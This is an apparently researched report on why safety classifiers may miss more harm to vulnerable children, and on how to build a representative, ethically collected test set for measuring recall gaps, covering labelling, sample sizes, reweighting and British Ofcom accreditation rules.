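A group can suffer more missed harm even if a classifier handles its writing perfectly well. If $E$ is the number of harmful messages that involve a group and $R$ is the classifier's recall on them, then

$$\text{missed harm} = E \times (1 - R).$$

The table compares groups of equal size.

| Case | Harmful messages | Recall | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison group | 100 | 80% | 20 |
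| Three times the exposure | 300 | 80% | 60 |
| Lower recall | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Three times the exposure and lower recall | 300 | 70% | 90 |

If a classifier has equal recall for two groups of children, the group exposed to harm three times as often has three times as many missed cases. A fall in recall from 80% to 70% raises misses by half, because the classifier then misses 30% of cases instead of 20%. A group with both the higher exposure and the lower recall has 4.5 times as many missed cases.

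Girls are around three times as likely as boys to become victims of online sexual abuse before 18, according to eSafety's 2024 study. British figures show a similar ratio. Among 13-to-15-year-olds, 13% of girls received a sexual message in the past year, and a quarter of those girls received one from an adult. That is about 3% of all girls in the age group, compared with about 1% of boys. If these ratios carry over to messages, a classifier with the same recall for everyone would miss about three times as much harm to girls as to boys, because girls are exposed to more of it and not because of how they spell.

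The exposure gap is smaller for children with additional needs, of whom 28% experience bullying by strangers, compared with 15% of other children. If recall on such messages is 80% for other children, it would have to fall to about 63% for children with additional needs to add as much missed harm as their extra exposure does.

The effect of a recall gap also depends on where recall starts. A drop from 95% to 85% triples the misses, while a drop from 50% to 40% raises them by a fifth. In the YouthSafe test, OpenAI's service caught only 5% of the unsafe snippets. At that level, even a group for which it caught nothing would have only about 5% more misses, so nearly all the difference in misses between groups would come from exposure.

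Raising recall equally for both groups reduces the difference in the number of missed messages but leaves the ratio unchanged. If recall rose from 80% to 95% in the threefold example, misses would fall from 60 to 15 in the more exposed group and from 20 to 5 in the other. The more exposed group would still have three times as many misses, but the difference would shrink from 40 messages to 10.

Complaints alone can't reveal a language gap, because their number depends on children's exposure to harm, the classifier's recall and how many children report what happened. In the Child Mind Institute study, only about one in five young people who had a negative experience reported it through the platform's tools. If one group reports a fifth of its missed cases and another reports a tenth, equal numbers of complaints would mean that the second group had twice as many missed cases.

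Counting children instead of messages can change which children a classifier appears to serve worse. At 80% recall, a child who receives one harmful message has an 80% chance of having it flagged. At 70% recall, a child who receives three has a 97% chance of having at least one flagged, if the classifier's errors are independent. Repeated harm is common. ONS found that a quarter of the 13-to-15-year-olds who received sexual messages got more than ten in the year. But errors on a child's own writing may well not be independent. If a child always spells a crucial word in the same unusual way, the classifier may make the same error every time, and three messages may then be little more likely to produce a flag than one.

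### Monitoring and false alarms

Vulnerable children may also get more attention from adults, which could make up for some of what a classifier misses, but in the British survey the extra help seems to come mostly after the harm. When harm occurred, 32% of parents of children with additional needs turned to somebody such as a teacher or counsellor, twice the share of other parents. But they were no more likely to have set parental controls (50%, against 51% of other parents) and less likely to have clear rules about time online (41%, against 52%).

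More time with AI tools also means more false alarms. Internet Matters reports that children with additional needs spend about 125 minutes a week with these tools, compared with about 75 for other children. If both groups write messages at the same pace, a guard model with the same false positive rate for both would wrongly flag children with additional needs about two-thirds more often. An unusual writing style could widen that gap. School staff who receive many false alarms about one pupil may also start to ignore alerts about that pupil, including real ones.

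### Plain disclosures

A badly spelled disclosure can still be easy to detect. In "my dad hit me agen and im scard", the words "dad hit me" are spelled correctly. Children with limited vocabulary may be easier to understand in some cases, because they may use fewer hints and euphemisms than a fluent teenager who writes that home is "a bit much lately". If so, recall could be higher for weak writers than for fluent ones on direct statements and lower on everything else, and an average across all statements would not show either difference.

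Detecting a disclosure is only useful if the service's policy covers it, and the policy gap that Egal and Taskin found affects good and bad spellers alike.

### Offenders' words

Grooming detectors may depend little on the child's writing, since an offender's requests and questions can be enough to reveal grooming. Bihani and Rayz's results on real victims' chats are consistent with this.

The offender's messages are often harder to classify than the child's. Adelaide University's *Grooming related messages reach almost two thirds of children* surveyed roughly 300 Australian children and found that the most common grooming-related messages from strangers were about shared interests and the child's life and relationships. Many harmless strangers write the same things. In eSafety's larger survey, *The online experiences of children in Australia*, 17% of children had experienced grooming-type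 behaviour, compared with almost two thirds who had received grooming-related messages in the Adelaide survey. Much of the difference probably comes from how widely each study defined grooming. Developers also have to choose a definition when they label a detector's training data.

A child's vulnerability can still make grooming harder to detect by affecting how the child behaves. A mother told Internet Matters that her autistic 12-year-old calls people he has just met in a game his friends. A child who sees a stranger as a friend is unlikely to report the stranger and may answer personal questions without objecting, which leaves the detector with less evidence. Schittenhelm and colleagues likewise suggest that some victims experience grooming as a real relationship and want it to continue.

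Street and colleagues' method is an exception because it has to recognize one user as a child. It could fail more often for children whose writing differs from the decoys' because they have a language disorder or are writing in a second language.

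## How to build a representative test set

To find out whether a classifier works less well for some groups of children, a team needs real messages from those children, reliable labels, and enough harmful examples from each group. Researchers have tried many of the necessary steps, but apparently never all of them together on children's text.

### Whose messages, and for what decision

The team should first write down which children the test set represents and what happens when the classifier flags their text. This description should be more specific than "children's messages." For example, "conversations of 10-to-15-year-olds in one game's chat, where a flag sends the conversation to a moderator" helps the team decide what counts as one item, which languages to include, and how many false alarms the moderators can handle.

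The decision also determines what counts as a correct flag. Vera Wilde reports in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) that prosecutors in one German state declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong. Somebody had hijacked their social media accounts and used them to post abuse material. The software may well have identified the material correctly, but its flags did not help prosecutors decide whom to investigate. A text classifier can likewise correctly flag a message as sexual when the child who received it does not need help.

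### Recruiting the children

The team should record each child's age band, languages, literacy, disabilities and the platforms they use. It should measure literacy with a short dictation or writing task rather than infer it from a diagnosis or home language.

Filling every combination of these traits is unrealistic. Four age bands, two language backgrounds, two literacy levels, disability or none, and three platforms make 96 combinations, which would require 19,200 harmful items at 200 each. It is better to choose two or three comparisons in advance, such as weak against typical spellers, and recruit enough children for those. The groups being compared should have a similar mix of the other traits, so that the weak spellers aren't also the youngest children or all from one app.

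Eligibility rules can exclude the children whom a test set most needs to include. According to *Calculating Connection vs. Risk* (2025), the Instagram donation project recruited through Facebook and Instagram adverts and youth organizations, and paid each donor $50. Donors had to be at least 13 and to have exchanged private messages with at least 15 people. Those rules leave out younger children and the most isolated teenagers. According to *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024), donors also had to speak English and to have had at least two conversations that felt unsafe or uncomfortable.

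The recruitment described in *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) is a better model. The researchers found adolescents aged 12 to 18 through routine depression and suicide-risk screening at participating practices and sorted them into four risk levels. They recruited extra people from the highest level and aimed for substantial representation of Black youth. A team studying spelling could recruit in a similar way through schools and speech therapists.

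A team that collects donated data should expect to lose many recruits. One study had 237 questionnaire records and 103 donated Instagram archives, but the researchers could match only 81 people across the two. At that rate, the team would have to recruit almost 300 people to get 100 donors with complete background information.

Teenagers who decline to donate their messages may differ from those who agree. Experts interviewed for *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* (2026) expected teenagers to distrust data donation, and one thought that being in a really high-risk situation could itself keep someone from donating. The team should therefore give everyone the questionnaire and the writing task before asking for messages, so that it can compare donors with those who decline.

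Licensing existing posts is cheaper than collecting new ones. *Teen Talk* (2024) licensed about five million posts by 400,000 users of a peer-support platform for young people, with the identifying details already removed. But the posts date from 2011 to 2020, and researchers can't go back and test how well the users could spell when they wrote them.

### Consent, privacy and abuse material

When people under 18 donate conversations, researchers usually get consent from a parent and separate agreement, called assent, from the child. Children should also be able to withhold conversations, as they could in the YouthSafe study. This protects them, but they may withhold the conversations most needed for the test, so the team should at least record how many each child withheld.

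Children with an abusive parent, and gay teenagers who haven't told their family, are unlikely to ask a parent to sign a permission form. American research rules allow an ethics board to waive parental permission in some cases, such as studies of abused or neglected children, if the study protects the child in another way. A team that wants to collect real disclosures of abuse at home will probably need such a waiver.

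Consent is a harder problem for the other people in a donated conversation, because they never agreed to share their messages. One of the experts in *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* questioned whether detection tools can work at all without everyone's consent. Keeping only the donor's half of each chat would avoid the problem, but it would make grooming and bullying nearly impossible to judge. The practical compromise is to keep both halves, disguise everyone's identity, and never release the text.

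Privacy law also restricts how a team can collect and use real messages. Under European and British data protection law, a message remains personal data as long as somebody could reasonably work out whom it concerns, even after the team replaces the names with codes. Information about health, sex life and sexual orientation gets extra protection, and a test set about self-harm and grooming contains a lot of it. In the United States, online services generally need a parent's consent to collect personal information from children under 13, which limits what a game company can gather.

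The law on abuse images is stricter still. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, noted in a December 2024 consultation that much of this material is illegal to hold unless a specific legal defence applies. A donated archive could contain such images, including pictures that the child took. In *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024) report that the Instagram project showed donors how to delete data before uploading and warned them not to upload any nudity involving a minor. A text-only project can go further by having the export tool remove all media from the archive while it is still on the child's own device, leaving a marker where each picture was.

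The team also has to decide what it will do if it finds a child in danger. The Instagram researchers prepared in case they had to report child abuse, according to Drexel University's *Sliding Out of My DMs*. Children should know before they donate their messages that the team may have to report abuse, even though some will then withhold the relevant messages.

### Removing identities and controlling access

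Removing names is harder in children's writing than in adults'. Software that looks for capital letters will miss the friend and the school in a message like "me n kaydn went st maris" (an invented example), so people have to check the result. They should replace each name with another of the same kind, and if a child spells a friend's name in two ways, the replacement should vary too. They should leave everything else unchanged, including misspellings, emoji, missing punctuation and the breaks between messages, because correcting the spelling would remove what the test is supposed to measure.

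Since the team can't publish the messages, outsiders have to study them where they are stored. The Instagram project's safeguards are a reasonable minimum. *Unfiltered* (2025) reports that researchers completed ethics training and a course on protecting minors, passed a background check, and worked on secured university storage without copying anything to their own computers. Any examples the team does publish also need care, because a search engine can find an exact quotation. Park and colleagues paraphrased theirs, although a paraphrase doesn't preserve the child's spelling.

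Developers can have their classifier tested without reading the messages. They send the program to the team, which runs it on the secure computers and returns only totals. This also prevents developers from training on the test set. This method doesn't work for services such as OpenAI's, which run only on the company's servers. Testing those means sending children's private messages to the company, so the team would need the donors' permission and a contract that forbids keeping the text.

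### Who should label what

Two groups should label each item. Young people should say what the message means, and clinicians or child-protection specialists should say how dangerous that is. The specialists need the young people's interpretation before they decide, or they will assess the risk of something the child didn't mean.

The young labellers should match the writers in age, language and community, since a 17-year-old may not know the slang of a ten-year-old. They also shouldn't have to read descriptions of abuse, so a specialist can screen the items first and show them only the phrases whose meaning is unclear.

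General crowd workers are a poor substitute for either group. *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* (2022), a survey of bullying research, warns that untrained workers may base their labels on offensive words instead of on whether anyone is being bullied. It recommends clear definitions and a qualifying test on items with known labels. The test helps only if those labels are right, so someone has to verify them first for children's messages.

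Annotators will still disagree about some labels. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had parents judge chatbot answers in some risk categories and clinicians judge them in the clinical ones. Annotators comparing two answers to the same prompt disagreed in 29.2% of 120 comparisons. A team building a test set should expect disagreement on a similar scale, although recognizing danger is a different task from choosing the better of two answers. The team should keep every annotator's label.

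Excluding the disputed items would inflate the classifier's measured recall. Suppose it catches 135 of the 150 messages that all the specialists consider harmful, and 20 of the 50 that only a majority do. Its recall is 90% on the first group but 78% on all 200 messages. The report should give both figures.

### How victims' labels differ from outsiders'

Two studies have compared the labels of the young people involved with those of outsiders, and both found large differences.

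Park and colleagues asked 100 people aged 13 to 21 to identify which of their own Instagram conversations were unsafe and which messages made them so. Six undergraduate research assistants then labelled the same conversations using the same definition of risk. Among messages containing images, video or audio, the participants flagged 41 and the assistants flagged 645, but both groups flagged only 12 of the same messages. Measured against the participants' labels, the assistants had a recall of 29% and a precision of 2%.

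The donors mostly flagged harassment aimed at them and advances from strangers. The assistants flagged sexual jokes between friends, and drinking and marijuana use that the donors had not considered unsafe. The assistants were between 18 and their early twenties, so being close in age to the donors did not ensure that they agreed on what was unsafe.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. A donor with a long history to go through may have marked only one or two messages in a bad conversation, while assistants went through every message. The study also covers media rather than text.

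*You Don't Know How I Feel* (Kim, Razi and colleagues, 2021) studied 2,000 text posts from TalkLife, a peer-support app whose users choose a category for each post. The researchers treated that choice as the user's label and had five undergraduates label the same posts, leaving out any that contained the word "bully". Classifiers trained on the users' labels had higher recall for bullying, while those trained on the students' labels had higher precision but caught mainly the obvious cases and missed posts that only implied bullying.

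Each post's author chose its category from a list of 33, so the labels are rough, and some posts filed under "Bullying" may be about the loneliness that followed it. Still, in most of these posts young people describe what happened to them, and these accounts are close to the disclosures a safety classifier has to recognize.

The recipient's label should decide whether a message was unwelcome, but the specialist's label should decide whether it was grooming, because the child may not recognize it. The team should choose the deciding label for each harm before it sees any results, and also publish the scores under the other label.

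### Matched pairs

Recall can differ between two groups for reasons other than language. Weak spellers may write about different topics, or hint at things others say outright. To isolate the effect of language, the team can pair each message with a standard English version that has the same meaning and label. If the classifier flags one version and passes the other, the difference must come from the wording.

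The rewriter puts the child's messages into standard English, so "i dont wana be hear any mor" becomes "I don't want to be here anymore," and leaves the other person's messages unchanged. A second person, who hasn't seen the original, labels the rewrite. If that label differs from the original's, the rewrite has changed the meaning and somebody has to redo it.

Some messages can't be rewritten in standard English without adding information the child never gave. In "he say not tell mum, he do it when she work", a rewriter has to choose between "he does it", which means the abuse is continuing, and "he did it", which means it may have stopped. The team should write both versions and mark the item as ambiguous. Otherwise, the classifier's failure on the original looks like a language problem, when a careful adult couldn't have settled the question either.

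Making the changes in stages shows which feature of the text affects the classifier. The first rewrite corrects only the spelling, the next adds punctuation and capitals, the third repairs the grammar, and the last replaces slang and words from other languages. A classifier that labels the text correctly once the spelling is fixed needs a spelling corrector or training on misspellings, while one that does so only after the last rewrite needs newer vocabulary.

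Some scores will change just because the wording changed. As a control, the rewriters should also reword some messages that are already in standard English. If rewording alone changes 3% of the decisions, a 4% change after spelling correction is little evidence that the spelling itself matters. The test set should also pair harmless messages with their corrected versions, to measure false alarms.

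The table shows invented results for 200 harmful messages from weak spellers.

| | Rewrite flagged | Rewrite missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original flagged | 156 | 4 |
| Original missed | 24 | 16 |

Recall is 80% on the children's original messages and 90% on the rewrites. The evidence for a language gap comes from the 28 messages where the classifier's decisions differ, because it caught only the rewrite in 24 of them and only the original in four. The 16 messages it missed in both versions have some other cause, such as a policy gap or missing context.

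The same pairs can show how much of a difference between groups comes from wording. Suppose typical spellers' recall is 90% on the originals and 92% on the rewrites. The gap between the two groups is then ten points on the originals and two points on the rewrites, so wording accounts for about eight of the ten points.

The nearest official equivalent to matched pairs is in the sample questions for developers in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026). (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) One question is whether developers run sensitivity tests to see how changes in the input affect bias. Another is about the effect of input characteristics, and its examples for text include length, vocabulary size and grammatical complexity, but not spelling.

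### Checking synthetic messages

If a team can't collect enough real messages and plans to have a language model write the rest, it should first check whether the classifier performs similarly on synthetic and real messages.

The team can start with a quick comparison of surface features, counting words per message, misspellings, textisms and emoji in both sets. It can then train a simple program to tell real messages from synthetic ones. If the program does little better than guessing on messages from donors left out of its training, the two sets are similar in the ways it can detect. Young people should try the same task, because they will notice correct slang that nobody their age would use.

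Running several safety classifiers on both real and synthetic messages is a more important check than comparing the text itself, because the messages can differ in ways that don't affect a classifier. Each classifier should have about the same recall and false positive rate on both sets, and the classifiers should rank in about the same order. The two sets have to match in harms and conversation lengths, or differences in difficulty will be confused with differences in style. A classifier may find text from its own model family easier to classify, so a model from a different family should write the synthetic messages.

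Nobody appears to have published this full check for children's text. The closest result is about training data. Yu and colleagues found that a guard model trained only on synthetic snippets raised many more false alarms than one also trained on real chats. This is a reason to be especially careful with synthetic harmless messages. If real messages are scarce, the team should probably use them for the harmless half of the test and for a smaller set of harmful messages to check the synthetic harmful ones against.

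### How many messages

Suppose the team wants to tell a recall of 90% in one group from 80% in another. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (the power). For true recalls $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of harmful items needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.16)}{0.01} \approx 196,$$

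or roughly 200. To find them without any preselection, the team has to divide by the base rate. In the Instagram data 2.1% of conversations were sexually risky, which gives about 9,500 conversations per group. In Park and colleagues' sample from the same project, the donors marked 13.1% of conversations as risky in any way, so a test of all risks together would need far fewer.

| Recall in the two groups | Harmful items per group | Conversations at 2.1% | Conversations at 13.1% |
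| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 70% | 60 | 2,900 | 460 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 9,500 | 1,500 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 13,800 | 2,200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 32,400 | 5,200 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes more than three times as many items. A team that can collect only 60 harmful items per group will detect a very large gap but will probably miss a moderate one.

Both base rates are probably too high for ordinary teenagers, because only donors who had had unsafe experiences could take part. At a base rate of 1%, finding 200 harmful items would require 20,000 conversations.

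The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which they aren't if many come from one child. To correct for this, the team has to multiply its sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of harmful items from each child and $\rho$ measures how alike the classifier's results are within one child (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical). The figures below for telling 90% from 80% assume $\rho = 0.3$, which is a guess.

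| Harmful items per child | Multiplier | Harmful items per group | Children per group | Conversations at 2.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 200 | 200 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 260 | 130 | 12,400 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 740 | 74 | 35,200 |

Recruiting more children is usually better than collecting more text from each child. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) used conversations from 26 adolescents, some of them at risk of suicide. The collection is valuable, but 26 people are too few to compare subgroups, however many messages each donated.

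Matched pairs need fewer items because each message serves as its own comparison. If recall is 80% on the originals and 90% on the rewrites, and the classifier's decisions differ in 14% of pairs, as in the invented table, about 110 harmful messages are enough. Comparing two separate groups takes 400 in total. Matched pairs are therefore a good starting point for a team with a small budget.

### Enriched samples

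Labelling 9,500 conversations per group to find 200 harmful ones wastes most of the specialists' time. With enriched sampling, they label every conversation likely to be harmful and only a random sample of the rest. The likely cases can be identified from the donors' own flags or by several different classifiers, but not by the classifier under test alone.

Suppose a group has 10,000 conversations and the screen picks out 1,000.

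| | Conversations | Labelled | Harmful | Caught by the classifier | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picked out | 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 120 | 1 |
| The rest | 9,000 | 900 | 6 | 1 | 10 |

The raw counts give a recall of 121 out of 156, or 78%. But the specialists labelled only one in ten of the remaining conversations, so each harmful one there stands for ten. The reweighted estimate is

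$$\text{recall} = \frac{120 + 10 \times 1}{150 + 10 \times 6} = \frac{130}{210} \approx 62\%.$$

Without reweighting, the raw figure overstates recall because the screen found the cases that are easy to find. The overstatement is largest for children whose messages the screen handles badly.

The saving makes the estimate less precise. Six conversations represent 60, so if the random part had contained ten harmful ones, with only one caught, the estimate would be 52%. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted items that would be as informative is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is $210^2 / (150 + 600) \approx 59$, far fewer than 200.

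Labelling half of the rest instead of a tenth would raise the figure to about 160 if the harmful share stayed the same, but the team would have to label 5,500 conversations instead of 1,900. The team can also sample more of the remaining conversations where it expects misses, for example those from weak spellers or from children who reported a bad experience in the questionnaire. It then weights each conversation by one divided by its chance of selection.

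Ofcom considered similar methods in 2024, when planning test sets for detecting terrorism and child abuse. It proposed including more harmful material than normally appears on services, and extra harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones. According to Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses*, Britain's National Crime Agency wanted the ratio of harmless to illegal items stated, which is necessary for interpreting a test's precision.

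### Reporting the results

The main result should be each group's recall at a fixed overall false positive rate. The team sets one threshold using messages from children outside the test set, for instance where the classifier flags 1% of all harmless conversations. It then reports each group's recall and false positive rate at that threshold, since a service normally applies the same threshold to everyone.

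Recall should also be compared at equal false positive rates, because equal recall at a shared threshold can be misleading. Suppose recall at the shared threshold is 80% for both typical and weak spellers, but the false positive rate is 1% for typical spellers and 3% for weak spellers. The classifier matches its recall for typical spellers only because it flags more of the weak spellers' writing. If the threshold for weak spellers were raised until their false positive rate fell to 1%, their recall might be 65%. Publishing both recall figures shows what the children would experience at the shared threshold and how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless text in each group.

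False positive rates require a separate sample size calculation. Distinguishing a 2% false positive rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 harmless conversations per group, which an unselected sample easily provides.

Every figure should have a confidence interval. If a classifier catches 160 of 200 harmful items, its recall is 80%, with a 95% interval of 74% to 85%. If it catches 16 of 20, its recall is also 80%, but the interval is 58% to 92%, which is too wide to distinguish a good classifier from a poor one. These intervals assume that the items are independent. When children contribute several items each, the team should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling children, keeping each child's messages together, instead of resampling single messages.

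The report should also state the classifier's version, the date of the messages, how much of the conversation the classifier received, and the number of children each figure is based on.

Slang goes out of date, so the test regularly needs a new batch of messages, perhaps every six months, from children recruited in the same way. The team should keep the old batches unchanged and run each new version of a classifier on all of them. If recall is lower on the newest batch, young people can replace its new slang with plain words. If recall then recovers, the slang caused the drop. If it doesn't, the new messages are probably harder for another reason.

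### What British regulation requires

Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. For the latter, the order can cover private messages. To be accredited, a product must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which ministers published on 4 September 2026 (UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026)).

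Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), the draft sent to ministers in May, has assessors score the developer's evidence and sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate. Each answer earns five points if the evidence is robust, one if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. Technical performance, fairness and robustness each count for 30% of the overall score and maintainability for 10%.

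| Part of the assessment | Minimum score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence on performance metrics | 80 |
| Each other objective | 40 |
| Each of the four principles | 60 |
| Overall | 60 |

A product can pass with large gaps in its evidence. Ofcom's sample questions include five on performance metrics, one of them about testing over an extended period. A developer who got full marks on the other four and zero on that one would score exactly 80, which is enough to pass. The pass mark for fairness is lower, so a developer could probably leave out the sensitivity tests altogether and still pass.

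The sample questions cover much of what a good test needs. The false positive rate is the only mandatory metric. For full marks, developers also need results broken down by language where relevant, regularly updated data, several labellers from diverse backgrounds, and comparisons with other methods on real rather than synthetic data. However, the breakdowns don't specifically include children's ages or literacy, and the labellers are moderators, with no mention of young people.

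Ofcom's 2024 consultation included a more direct approach, independent testing on data that developers hadn't seen, with thresholds for measures that included recall. Ofcom has since rejected mandatory independent testing in favour of the audit, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The difficulty of holding the data may be part of the reason, since the National Crime Agency had asked who would legally supply, check and store such test sets. An audit avoids that problem but depends on the developer having its own representative test set.

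In June 2025 Ofcom proposed adding to its codes of practice for ordinary services a measure that some services use automated detection, which it calls proactive technology, against grooming as well as abuse images. The lawyer Graham Smith objected that Ofcom's criteria for such technology described a qualitative process and set no concrete parameters (Smith (2025), in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*). In the decisions it announced on 16 November 2026, Ofcom recommends the technology for detecting images of child sexual abuse that nobody has identified before (Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026)). The announced measures against grooming are limits on contact from strangers, with age checks where a service doesn't apply those limits to everyone, and neither involves reading a child's messages.

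The government put the changes before Parliament the same day, as four amended codes and a new one on proactive technology (DCMS, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice*, 2026). According to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the codes. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms. If it returns to grooming in that consultation, it will have to decide what evidence of accuracy to accept for text.
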